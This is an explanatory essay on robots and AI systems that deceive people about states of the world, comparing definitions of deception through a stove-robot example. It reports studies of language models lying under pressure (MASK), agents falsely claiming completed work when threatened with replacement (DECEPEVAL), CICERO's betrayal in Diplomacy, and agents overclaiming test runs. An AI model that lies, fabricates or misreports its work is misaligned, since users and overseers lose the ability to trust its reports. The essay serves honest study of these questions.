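# Deception by robots and AI systems about objects and states of the world

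## What does it mean for a robot to deceive someone about the world?

A home robot that tells its owner the stove is off when a burner is still on misinforms her about something outside itself. If the falsehood also serves some purpose other than informing her, robot ethicists call it *external state deception*, a misleading signal from a robot or AI system about a state of affairs in the world. A care robot might wrongly report that a patient has taken a pill, a navigation app might show a police patrol that is not there, and a software agent might claim to have changed a file it never touched. Someone could check each of these reports against the facts. A robot that feigns fondness for its owner misleads her about itself, which raises different problems.

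Research on the subject is young and fairly small. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2024), a systematic review of work on human–robot interaction, found only sixteen experiments that met its criteria, published between 2010 and 2023. All sixteen measured how a robot's deliberate deception affected the people subjected to it. The review also notes that scholars disagree about what deception is. Some count every display of emotion by a robot, and even its human-like features, because people may take the display for real. A definition that broad does not help with the stove example, where the owner knows she is talking to a machine and the question is what would make its wrong answer deceptive.

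### Robots, assistants and agents

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher proposed the definition and the three types of robot deception that later researchers have built on. He defines a robot as an embodied artificial agent, meaning a programmed entity that can sense its surroundings, process what it senses and act on those surroundings. Read strictly, this definition excludes the voice assistant on a phone. But a machine can say or write something false about the weather without having a body, and Danaher himself uses the example of a user asking Siri, Apple's assistant, about the weather to show how a machine's statement could mislead someone.

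Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, made a similar point to Gizmodo in 2017. He grouped a traffic app, a car salesperson and a workplace robot as sources whose claims a listener can weigh and, if necessary, discount. An agent here means an AI system that takes actions through tools or a body. Another reason to include software agents, such as those that edit files or book flights, is that they change something, or fail to, and then report on it, like the robot in the kitchen.

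Esposito and colleagues excluded disembodied systems such as language models from their review, reasoning that a body affects both how designers build deceptive behaviour and how people perceive it. That is a good reason to be careful when applying experimental results from robots to chatbots, but it does not require a second definition of deception. A body gives a robot more ways to mislead, such as pointing at the wrong drawer or nodding when the answer is no.

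### A signal, a broken norm and an ulterior end

Danaher based his definition on an account of deceptive speech that Bridewell developed with the philosopher Alistair Isaac. On their view, conversation depends on *standing norms*, the expectations that speakers share about what a conversation is for and how to take part in it. In the best-known list, from the philosopher of language Paul Grice, speakers are expected to say enough but not too much, say what they believe to be true, stay on the subject, and be clear. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac (2018) treat such norms as a ranked set of goals, of which a speaker tries to satisfy as many as possible. The norms can conflict. For example, a man whose friend asks for an opinion of the friend's singing may rank politeness above truthfulness. They argue that deception proper begins when a speaker ranks some other goal, an *ulterior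 motive*, above the standing norms, as when a used-car salesman puts selling the car above telling the truth.

An earlier paper, *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014), gives a more formal version. It assigns every speaker a default goal, T, of stating P only if they believe P. Any ordinary goal that overrides T counts as ulterior in the paper's technical sense, even if the speaker is open about it. A listener does not have to know which goal it is. For example, when a hospital patient with a severe headache asks for Vicodin, an addictive painkiller, the doctor needs to work out whether the patient wants something besides relief, but does not yet need to know whether that is recreation or resale.

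Whether a speaker is deceiving someone depends on more than whether the statement is true. Bridewell and Isaac give three readings of a salesman's claim that "These wheels are in great condition." If he knows the wheels are bad, he is lying. If he neither knows nor cares, he is *bullshitting*, the philosophers' term for speaking with no regard for truth. If the wheels are fine but he mentions them to distract the buyer from the engine, he is *paltering*, or misleading someone with a truth. Checking only the wheels would expose the lie, and the bullshit if the wheels turn out to be bad, but not the paltering.

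Isaac and Bridewell arrange these possibilities by what the speaker believes and whether an ulterior motive is at work. Their scheme carries over to the stove if the robot's stored data stand in for belief:

| The robot's data on the burner | "The stove is off," with an ulterior motive | "The stove is off," with none |
|---|---|---|
| Burner on | Lie | Slip of the tongue |
| No reading | Bullshit | Ignorance |
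| Burner off | Paltering | False belief, if the burner is in fact on |

When a robot palters, its answer matches its data, but it gives that answer to head off another question, such as one about the freezer door it left open. Isaac and Bridewell add *pandering*, in which the speaker chooses a statement because the listener wants to hear it, as when a robot tells an owner who is already in bed that the stove is off.

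Sorting falsehoods this finely matters because they call for different responses. If the robot's answer came from a stale reading, the owner should get the sensor fixed. But if the robot had an ulterior motive, fixing the sensor won't help, and she needs to find out what the robot was trying to achieve by giving that answer.

Danaher thought this account useful but incomplete, because it dealt only with speech. By his own definition, a robot deceives when (a) it uses a signal, (b) the use violates the expectations or norms that people usually attach to signals of that kind, and (c) this serves an ulterior end traceable to the robot or a third party.

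Condition (a) also covers any nonverbal signal, such as posture, gaze, facial expression or gesture. For example, the stove robot could mislead its owner by giving a thumbs-up from the kitchen door.

Condition (b) applies to all these signals in the way Grice's maxims apply to talk. People expect an answer to "Is the stove off?" to be true and a pointing arm to point at the thing in question. Danaher says that robots usually break such expectations by sending a false or misleading signal, but he leaves room for paltering, in which every word is true. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) also allows for this by including the omission of details in external state deception. For example, a robot asked whether the kitchen is safe could truthfully answer "The door is locked and the lights are out" but omit that a burner is on.

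Condition (c) separates deception from mere error, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. In reply to the objection that machines have no motives, Danaher argues that even a simple algorithm has an output that it "aims" to produce. He thinks it matters more whose goal it is. A sophisticated robot might develop a deceptive sub-goal while pursuing another objective, but in many cases the goal will belong to whoever designed or sold the machine. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which one man woos a woman with letters that another man wrote. Suppose the stove robot's manufacturer has tuned it to finish the evening check quickly because customers give short checks better ratings. The goal is then the manufacturer's, and condition (c) holds even if the robot has no motives. Whether deception also requires an intention to deceive is a separate dispute.

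The owner hears the same statement whether the robot has a broken sensor or a commercially convenient shortcut, so she can't tell which caused it. Where nobody has established what purpose a falsehood served, *false account* is the safer term. It covers any untrue or misleading statement to a user about the world or about work done, whatever its cause.

Politeness also makes condition (c) awkward. Bridewell and Isaac count politeness among the standing norms, so a kind untruth looks like a conflict between those norms and not like the result of an ulterior motive. But in the Gizmodo interview, Isaac gave a compliment on a colleague's haircut as a classic case of socially positive deception. Rosero and colleagues also count kind untruths as deception. They describe deception as breaking a standing norm, possibly for the sake of another norm that supersedes it, and their example is praising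 a haircut to cheer up a depressed friend. This view works better for machines. If a burner is on and the robot says the stove is off so that an anxious owner can sleep, the statement still serves an end other than informing her. Calling this deception leaves open whether it was wrong.

### What the signal is about

Danaher sorts robot deception by what the robot's signal is about. A robot can deceive someone about the outside world or about itself. In deceiving someone about itself, it may either pretend to have something it lacks or conceal something it has.

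- **External state deception** concerns some state of affairs outside the robot. His example is a medical diagnostics robot that gives a patient a misleading impression of her health in order to tempt her into treatment she does not need.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. A robot might turn its eyes to a person and appear to look at her although it cannot see at all.
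- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from a person, as if to give her privacy, while a concealed camera goes on recording.

The stove example is external state deception, the first of Danaher's three types. He gives it a single paragraph because he considers it practically important but philosophically ordinary: whatever rules apply to a human who misleads someone about the world should also apply to a robot. Most of his article is about the other two types, and he argues that one of them, superficial state deception, is usually not deception at all.

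People without a stake in the theory do seem to notice a difference between the three types. Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 participants one of three short written scenarios, one for each type, and asked how deceptive the robot was and whether they approved. Participants rated the hidden-state robot the most deceptive and approved of it least. They found the other two about equally deceptive, but generally approved of the external-state robot and not of the superficial-state one. The size of the difference is harder to judge because each type had its own story and the settings varied between medical, domestic and retail. According to the publisher's summary, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), the robot in the external-state story lied to spare someone pain. Participants might have been much less forgiving of the diagnostics robot, which misleads about the same sort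 of fact for money.

### Who is deceived, for whose benefit, and how

An older scheme ignores the content of the deception. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, Shim and Arkin (2013), who thought robotics lacked basic definitions of robot deception, classify cases along three dimensions. The first is whether the target is a human or a non-human, such as an animal or another robot. The second is whom the deception benefits. It is *self-oriented* if it benefits the deceiver and *other-oriented* if it benefits the one deceived; *Robot Deception*, Shim's page about the research, gives the white lie "you look great today!" as an example of the latter. The third is the method, which is physical if it works through the robot's body and behavioural if it works through what the robot represents and does. With two options on each dimension, the scheme has eight types.

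The stove robot deceives a human, and its method is behavioural because it misleads her with a statement. The second dimension, who benefits, depends on facts the example leaves out. If the answer is meant to let the owner sleep, the deception is other-oriented. If it is meant to shorten the evening check, the manufacturer benefits. The manufacturer is neither the robot nor the owner, so the scheme has no obvious place for this case unless the manufacturer counts as the deceiver. Esposito and colleagues take roughly this view, holding that a robot cannot, strictly speaking, deceive anyone and is only an instrument of its developers.

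They also found experiments that fit neither option. In one, a robot gave players wrong suggestions in a memory card game, which helped neither the players nor the robot; the researchers wanted to measure trust. In another, a robot's lies influenced how fast people drove in a simulator, again to nobody's advantage. These lies still served an ulterior end, that of the experimenters, so Danaher's third condition covers them even though a choice between self and other does not.

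The two schemes work well together because they classify different aspects of a deception. Esposito and colleagues first ask whether a deception concerns the outside world or the robot's own state, then apply Shim and Arkin's dimensions. Under this combined scheme, a robot that secretly evened out the wins in a whack-a-mole game, by awarding close rounds to whoever had lost most, engaged in external, other-oriented deception. A robot that denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner engaged in external, self-oriented deception.

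### Where the robot ends and the world begins

That last placement may look odd. A robot's mistake is surely a fact about the robot, so why should a false denial of it count as deception about the world? The same question arises whenever a machine reports on its own work. Compare four things that the home robot might say:

1. "The stove is off."
2. "I turned the stove off."
3. "I checked the stove."
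4. "I can tell from here whether the stove is on."

The first is plainly about the world, and the fourth is plainly about the robot. If the robot has no means of sensing the stove at a distance, it has claimed a capacity that it lacks, which is superficial state deception. The middle two have the robot as their grammatical subject, but they report finished actions. Danaher lists intentions, desires, capacities and identity as the things that a signal about the agent might concern, and a finished action is none of these. It happened at a certain time and place, and it usually left evidence. If the robot turned the stove off, the knob has moved and the burner is cooling, so the owner can check the claim in the kitchen without any view about what goes on inside the machine.

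Esposito and colleagues sort their cases the same way. They classify both the robot that shifted the blame and a robot that misreported its move in rock-paper-scissors as external cases. The move was the robot's own, but its hand had been in plain view.

"I checked the stove" is closer to the line between the world and the robot's own state, because looking at a stove does not change it. Any trace of the check is in the robot's own records, such as a timestamped camera frame or sensor query. The claim can still reasonably count as one about the world, because a log entry records an event rather than a capacity or a state of mind, and an outsider can read it. It fits less comfortably there than the knob does, since the records are inside the robot and could be considered part of its state. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the system's own record shows it did not do. Software agents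 can overclaim as readily as robots, for example by reporting that a program passed its tests when the log contains no test run.

Movement poses the opposite problem, since it takes place out in the world and yet may mislead only about what the robot is going to do. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, studied a robot arm that reaches for one of two bottles while leading an onlooker to expect the wrong one. Their model begins with what the onlooker expects, which is that the arm will move efficiently. Let S be the starting point, Q the arm's present position, C the cost of the path so far, and V_G(x) the lowest possible cost of getting from x to a goal G. The probability that the onlooker assigns to G is then proportional to

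P(G) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where P(G) is how likely G seemed before the arm moved. A goal scores high when reaching it by way of Q costs scarcely more than going there directly. To deceive, the planner chooses the path that keeps the probability of the true goal as low as possible over the whole movement.

With two bottles, this means bending the path towards the wrong one, a strategy that Dragan and colleagues call exaggerating. The arm can also switch back and forth between the bottles, or stay ambiguous and keep both equally likely until the last moment. Six volunteers asked to design deceptive paths for a simple two-dimensional robot exaggerated in 67 per cent of cases, switched in 14 per cent and stayed ambiguous in about 5 per cent. In the model, an exaggerated path makes the onlooker confident in the wrong bottle, while an ambiguous one leaves her at roughly fifty-fifty,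 which may explain the volunteers' preference.

A robot arm's deceptive path can meet all three of Danaher's conditions. The path is the signal, the expectation of efficient movement is the norm, and the ulterior end might be to win a game. But the deception is about the arm's goal, and Danaher counts intentions as facts about the agent. Esposito and colleagues likewise classify deceptive paths as deception about the robot's own state.

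A deception is better classified by where the relevant fact lies when the robot gives the signal. While the arm is still moving, nothing on the table shows which bottle it will take, because that choice exists only in the planner. Once the gripper has closed on the left-hand bottle, anyone can see which one it took, and a robot that then reports having taken the right-hand one is deceiving people about the world. An onlooker misled about the robot's plan also has a false expectation about the world, namely about which bottle will leave the table. But almost any false belief about an agent's intentions leads to false predictions, so counting those predictions would put nearly every hidden plan in the external category and make the distinction much less useful.

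## Can a machine deceive without intending to?

Robots fit the standard philosophical definition of deception badly. James Mahon writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. If a home robot tells its owner that the stove is off while a burner is on, this counts as deception only if the robot believes the burner is on, intends her to think otherwise, and causes her to think so.

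All three conditions are hard to apply to machines. Deceiving someone requires actually misleading them, but lying does not. If the owner distrusts the robot and gets up to look, it may have lied to her, but it has not deceived her. A robot's log records what it said, not what she came to believe, and many tests of AI systems have no listener.

A definition that requires belief is harder to apply to machines, because people disagree about whether machines have beliefs. Danaher, whose definition requires an ulterior end instead, points out that a robot may be deceiving people about its beliefs and intentions.

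Philosophers disagree about whether even a person can deceive without intending to. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi wrongly believes there is no philosophy talk on Friday, tells Paul so, and he believes her. Some philosophers say she has deceived him by mistake. Many others say she has only misled him, and use "deceive" only for misleading someone on purpose.

### Accuracy and honesty

The belief condition is easier to work with if researchers test what a system represents as true when nothing is pushing it to say otherwise. A statement is accurate if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the system represents as true. For example, a robot that passes on a wrong sensor reading is honest but inaccurate.

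Someone can also intend to deceive without succeeding. Mahon cites Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance, the comrade is there. The prisoner has lied, but his statement was true, so he has deceived nobody about where his comrade is.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues argued in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that AI developers often mistook tests of accuracy for tests of honesty. A model that knows more gets more answers right and so looks more honest, even if it is just as likely to contradict what it knows. Their benchmark, MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), therefore compares the truth about a proposition (T), the model's belief (B) and what the model says under pressure (S). The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth (B = T), and it lies if its statement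 contradicts its belief (S ≠ B).

One proposition in the benchmark concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. To test a proposition, the researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, a realistic request, such as one for a press statement or a grant proposal, that gives it a reason to say something false. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, the model has no belief about the fact and cannot be lying about it. A second language model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

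*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. In the simplest, the situation gives the model a reason to misreport a well-known fact. In another, the model's private instructions contain the facts but encourage it to tell the user something else. The other four involve standing by an earlier falsehood, making up statistics, continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods, and writing disinformation on request. A user who asks for disinformation is not deceived, because she knows what she is getting, but her readers may be.

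Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among ten leading ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Across 27 models of different sizes, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which justified measuring honesty separately from accuracy. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because smaller models contradict themselves more often and the test cannot identify lies by an inconsistent model.

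Some evidence suggests that MASK detects more than confusion. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned persona and asked whether its previous answer had been a lie, its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6 per cent of cases. But MASK cannot settle the dispute over intention, because its designers built the intent to mislead into the prompts and did not check for it separately. It also ignores omissions, so it does not flag statements that are true but misleading.

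Its notion of belief is also open to question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a change of context easily changes what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that misstates the poverty rate in a press statement might be lying, or it might be playing a press officer who lies, though I doubt the difference would matter to anyone reading the statement.

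### Deception requires an intention

People who think deception requires an intention want to distinguish it from accidents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists ways of saying something false without lying, including jokes, fiction, role play and error. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, asks for evidence both that the system misleads someone and that it privately holds an accurate representation of the facts. Where experimenters can't show both, the paper advises caution with words like "deception".

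In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory writes that a machine would need a *theory of mind* to intend to deceive. It would have to understand itself to some degree and be able to reason about what others want, intend and are likely to do. But she says AI agents can learn to hide information or give false information without understanding what deception is.

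The main difficulty for the view that deception requires intent is one that *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises about manipulation: a definition that depends on the manipulator's intentions will miss cases where the AI system is itself the source and has either no intentions or only opaque ones. Under such a definition of deception, a robot that had learned to conceal lit burners, and did so every night because it was rewarded for it, would not count as deceptive.

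### A goal is enough

A definition of deception can keep intention but explain it through what a system would do in other circumstances. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes such an account by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the other policy would become at least as attractive if the outcome were guaranteed.

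Suppose the stove robot earns 10 points if its owner goes to bed and 1 point for a correct report. A burner is on. If the robot says "on", she gets up to deal with the stove and it earns 1 point. If it says "off", she goes to bed and it earns 10, so it says "off". If she would go to bed whatever it said, "off" would still earn 10 points but "on" would earn 11, so the robot would tell the truth. Getting her to bed was therefore its reason for the falsehood. A robot that only repeats the reading from a broken sensor would say "off" in both cases, so getting her to bed would not be its reason.

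*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in terms of behaviour alone, so nobody has to look inside the machine for a mental state. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. In the paper's example, a weak player in a war game defends its position as a strong one would. The weak player would retreat if its opponent were never going to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.

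Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a looser version in *AI Deception*. A system deceives, on their definition, when it systematically produces false beliefs in people as a means to something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, though they think some AI systems may well have them. They argue that even if a language model only ever plays roles, as some critics say, it can still learn to play deceptive ones. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), refers to outcomes that benefit the system itself. A strict reading of that would exclude a robot that lies to spare its owner worry.

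*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied a goal-directed definition to recent models. It gives AI agents the relevant facts, for example an explicit message that a file does not exist, so that ignorance cannot explain a false report of having downloaded it. Each task comes in a neutral version and a version with an inducement, such as a warning that failure could lead to replacement. On tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, the deception rate of OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol rose from 2.2 per cent to 36.8 per cent with an inducement. The false reports look goal-directed because they became so much more common when there was something to gain. But a difference in rates does not show that any particular report was goal-directed, and some models gave false reports fairly often without any inducement.

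The objection to Park and colleagues' definition is that it is too broad. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts the definition as a way to classify risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model said something false. A language model may repeat a popular misconception only because its training made the false sentence a likely continuation. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the system was imitating text, not pursuing truth. Since almost every trained system is optimised for something other than truth, almost any recurring error could qualify. Ward and colleagues propose a narrower test, but it requires someone to vary the outcome and observe what the system does, which the owner of a stove robot can't do.

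### Only the effect matters

In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) notes that people normally expect the truth. If a robot leaves them with a false belief, he thinks its intentions matter much less than their expectations and experience. He worries about trust because people who find that they have been misled may become less cooperative, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. He sees no betrayal where people expect deceit, as in a bluffing game.

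A definition of this kind also appeals to writers of safety standards, because they can apply it without a theory of machine minds. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines deceptive behaviour as actions or outputs that reliably mislead others, including cases where the system has simply learned a wrong model of the world.

If deception doesn't require intent, broken instruments count as deceivers. Mahon objects similarly to the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", under which a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. An owner told that her robot "deceived" her in this sense still doesn't know whether to replace a part or stop trusting the robot.

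Sætra counts only successful attempts as deception, so the same robot running the same program would deceive a trusting owner but not a suspicious one. He can still call both attempts "deceptive behaviour", but then something other than their effect has to make them deceptive.

### The machine is only an instrument

Although Sætra judges deception by its effects, he does not think the robot is the deceiver. He compares it to an elaborate costume that its designer wears to a masquerade. Esposito and colleagues follow him in their review. In a later paper, *RoboLeaks*, three of them and another colleague write that robots "cannot deceive in the human sense" but that people can program them to mislead.

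This fits how people talk about simpler machines. Mahon notes that someone can lie to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine, but nobody would say the cash machine had lied. A little evidence suggests that the public sees robots this way too. Rosero and colleagues found that participants attributed hidden state deception, such as secret filming, more to the robot's designers than to the robot. That result may not apply to false statements about the world.

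The hardest case for this view is a machine that deceives against its makers' wishes. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and tried to train it to be "largely honest and helpful". Park and colleagues examined its game records and found that in one game, playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The deception concerned CICERO's own plans rather than the outside world, but it matters here because nobody at Meta seems to have wanted England misled.

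Sætra replies that makers remain responsible even for actions they could not have foreseen, because they chose to build an unpredictable machine. He may be right about responsibility, but a dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without having bitten anyone, and Meta can likewise be responsible for CICERO's promise to England without having deceived England. The review by Esposito and colleagues doesn't cover such cases, because it included only deliberately programmed behaviour.

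### Is fabrication error, bullshit or deception?

Fabrication means stating a value, source or result that the system never obtained. A stove robot fabricates if it gives a burner temperature without taking a reading. Calling this an error seems too weak, because an error usually starts from an actual input, such as a misread dial, and the robot had none. But "lie" seems too strong, because the robot may have no information that contradicts the figure.

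Philosophers take the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. In a machine, comparing its answers with its sensor data would show the difference. A robot that says "off" precisely when its sensor shows a lit burner is behaving like a liar, while one whose answers bear no relation to the sensor is behaving like a bullshitter. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures this indifference with a score, the Bullshit Index, and compares models before and after further training.

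*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and argues that a common training method makes language models indifferent to truth by design. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. The essay argues that these ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. I think this overstates the case, because raters can mark an answer down when they notice it is false. The argument is much stronger when they can't tell. Someone who rates the stove robot's answers without seeing the stove will prefer a confident "off" to "I haven't looked", even if the burner is on.

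Whether bullshit is also deception depends on how deception is defined. In another of Mahon's cases, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe, but convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under the traditional definition, Michael has not deceived her, because he didn't believe the bridge was unsafe. He has deceived her under a modified definition from the philosopher Thomas Carson, which requires only that the deceiver not believe what he is getting the other person to believe.

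When a machine fabricates an answer, it helps to separate the fact it states from its claim to know that fact. The robot may have no information about how hot the burner is, so the temperature it gives is bullshit. But if it adds "I've just measured it" and its log contains no measurement, that claim is much closer to a lie, and much easier to prove false, because it contradicts the robot's own records.

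### Five versions of the stove statement

In each row below, a burner is on and the owner goes to bed believing that the whole stove is off. If she got up and checked, the case would be only an attempted deception under most of these definitions.

| Why the robot answers as it does | Intention is required | A goal is enough | Only the effect matters | The machine is an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
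| Failed sensor: the reading wrongly shows every burner off | No | No | Yes | No |
| Guess: it has not looked, and "off" is the usual answer at this hour | No, unless it means to convince her regardless | Only if guessing gains it something, such as a finished task | Yes | Only if the maker had a reason to prefer guesses to "I don't know" |
| Trained to reassure: it detects the burner, but owners' ratings have favoured soothing answers | Only if a trained tendency counts as an intention | Yes | Yes | Only if the maker wanted owners to believe falsehoods |
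| Maker hiding a fault: the maker knows that the sensor fails and makes the robot say "off" when it does | Yes, by the maker | Yes, if the purpose of the design counts as the goal | Yes | Yes, by the maker |
| True but misleading: it detects the back burner and says "The front burners are off" because this ends the check sooner | Only if a learned strategy counts as an intention | Yes | Yes | Only if the maker wanted owners misled |

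The hidden fault is the only case that all four views can readily call deception, and there the deceiver is clearly a human. The effect-based column has "yes" for all five cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The robot trained to reassure divides opinion most. Its maker may have wanted only satisfied customers, and the robot may have no intention in the philosophical sense, yet it detected that the burner was on and said it was off.

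The misleading truth is awkward for a different reason. It would pass a test like MASK, because the robot's words match its data.

### Which disagreements matter in practice

The argument over the failed sensor is mostly about words. Everyone can agree that the part broke, that the owner believed something false and that nobody wanted her to. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, uses "deception" broadly enough to cover such cases, but concedes that "misleading output" might be a better label. The choice matters little if writers say which they mean. The argument over the hidden fault is also mostly about words. The facts and the remedy are the same whether the robot deceived the owner or the maker deceived her through the robot, though who is legally responsible is a separate question.

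Whether a falsehood serves a goal affects what people should expect next. The robot trained to reassure may also mislead its owner about the freezer or the back door, and fixing it means changing what its training rewards, not its sensor. The test of guaranteeing the outcome is therefore worth the trouble for anyone able to run it.

The definition of deception also determines what an auditor can count. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, looks for *material misrepresentation*, meaning a false impression about something that matters, and excludes trivial errors and clearly marked fiction or role play. It rejects a definition limited to intentional falsehoods because a transcript does not reveal intent. It also rejects counting only flatly false statements, which would miss invented sources and misleading omissions. "The front burners are off" rightly counts as misrepresentation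 by this standard. OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents report work they did not do, also requires no inference about intent.

An auditor who works this way can establish that the robot gave its owner a false account of her stove without first determining whether it intended to deceive her. But the robot with the failed sensor and the robot trained to reassure could produce identical transcripts. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the sensor data or a second run in which the robot is no longer rewarded for reassuring the owner.

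## How does deception about the world differ from emotional deception?

*Emotional deception* means leading a person to believe that a machine has feelings, or cares about them, when it does not. A person can check a robot's report about a stove by looking at the stove, but they have no comparable way to check a robot's claim that it cares about them. Emotional deception is a form of superficial state deception, which Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*, describes as probably the most discussed type of robot deception.

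Suppose a robot reminds an elderly man each morning to take his blood-pressure pill. If it tells him "You've taken today's pill" while the pill is still in its box, it has misled him about the world. It would mislead him about itself by saying "I was worried about you this morning" when it has no feelings. Both statements might help the robot's maker, but they affect the man differently, and correcting one does little about the other.

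### What counts as emotional deception

Sherry Turkle studies people's relationships with machines at MIT. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she recalls that people in the early days of AI accepted that simulated thinking might be thinking, but held that "simulated feeling is not feeling, and simulated love is never love". Turkle is concerned with machines that present themselves as having feelings and needs. When they make eye contact or follow someone around a room, they press what she calls "Darwinian buttons", evolved triggers that lead people to recognise a creature as worth relating to.

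One of Turkle's examples is Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing-home resident whose son had broken off contact with her. Ruth decided that Paro, a robotic seal, was as depressed as she was. She comforted herself by stroking it and telling it that she knew things were hard. Ruth's feelings were real even though Paro had none, and Turkle asks whether attachments that rest on such a fiction can be good for people.

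In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh identifies and questions three claims in the critics' complaint: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of entity they are not. Current robots have no intentions, and their designers usually want people to get on with the robot, not to fool them. Children enjoy films about talking bears, and nobody objects that the bears' emotions are artificial. The third claim assumes a sharp line between what a thing is and how it appears, which some philosophers reject. Coeckelbergh suggests asking whether a robot's emotional response is appropriate to the situation, not whether it is authentic. He still advises designers to avoid provoking the complaint if they want people to trust their robots.

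Of the three claims, only the one about intention has a counterpart in the pill case. The false report doesn't depend on the robot seeming to be alive or to feel anything. A plastic dispenser could mislead the man just as badly by displaying "Dose taken" on a small screen.

### A field study in two retirement villages

Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied whether these concerns arise in practice by taking Pepper, a humanoid robot, to two retirement villages. They recruited 17 older adults and analysed the results for 14 of them, aged 61 to 90. Each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which Pepper taught them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient or the modern world.

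Ten participants had four sessions with an emotive version of the robot and four with a neutral version, in varying order. The other four participants, the control group, met only the neutral version. When the emotive Pepper was meant to seem happy, it spoke faster and at a higher pitch, lifted its chin and made larger arm movements. When it was meant to seem sad, it did the opposite. The researchers deliberately kept the emotional display mild.

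The researchers had no direct measure of emotional deception, so they looked for signs of it in questionnaires about how far people accepted the robot and how they perceived it. For example, if people rated the emotive robot as more intelligent or more of a social being, its display might have deceived them. The researchers also asked nine questions about attachment.

The ten people who had met the emotive robot rated Pepper as more of a social presence than the control group did (p = 0.046). But this was the only difference between the groups in the main analysis, which covered thirteen scales, and one result that close to the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be chance. The same ten people gave Pepper similar ratings after its emotive and neutral sessions. That comparison tests more directly whether the display made a difference.

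Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over the four weeks. The two people who became highly attached had both met the emotive robot. In interviews at the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 said it had, and all three found this acceptable, because otherwise the robot would have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others said they had thought of it as a machine all along.

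These results are mildly reassuring about short, educational sessions with a robot that shows a little emotion. They may not apply to the people critics worry about most, since 13 of the 14 participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely. With only four people in the control group, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect.

### Evidence, harm and correction

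Van Maris and colleagues had difficulty measuring emotional deception. That difficulty would not arise with the pill, because a researcher could count the pills in the box, ask the man whether he thought he had taken one, and compare his answer with the count.

| | "You've taken today's pill" | "I was worried about you" |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | An event in the man's kitchen | The robot's feelings |
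| Available evidence | The pillbox and the number of pills left | The robot's behaviour and design, with no agreed test |
| How it influences him | He believes it and acts on it | He responds to the robot as to someone who cares |
| Typical harm | A bad decision, such as skipping a dose | Misplaced attachment, dependence, or telling the robot private things |
| What would correct it | Showing him the pill and fixing the cause of the report | Explaining what the robot is and changing how it behaves |

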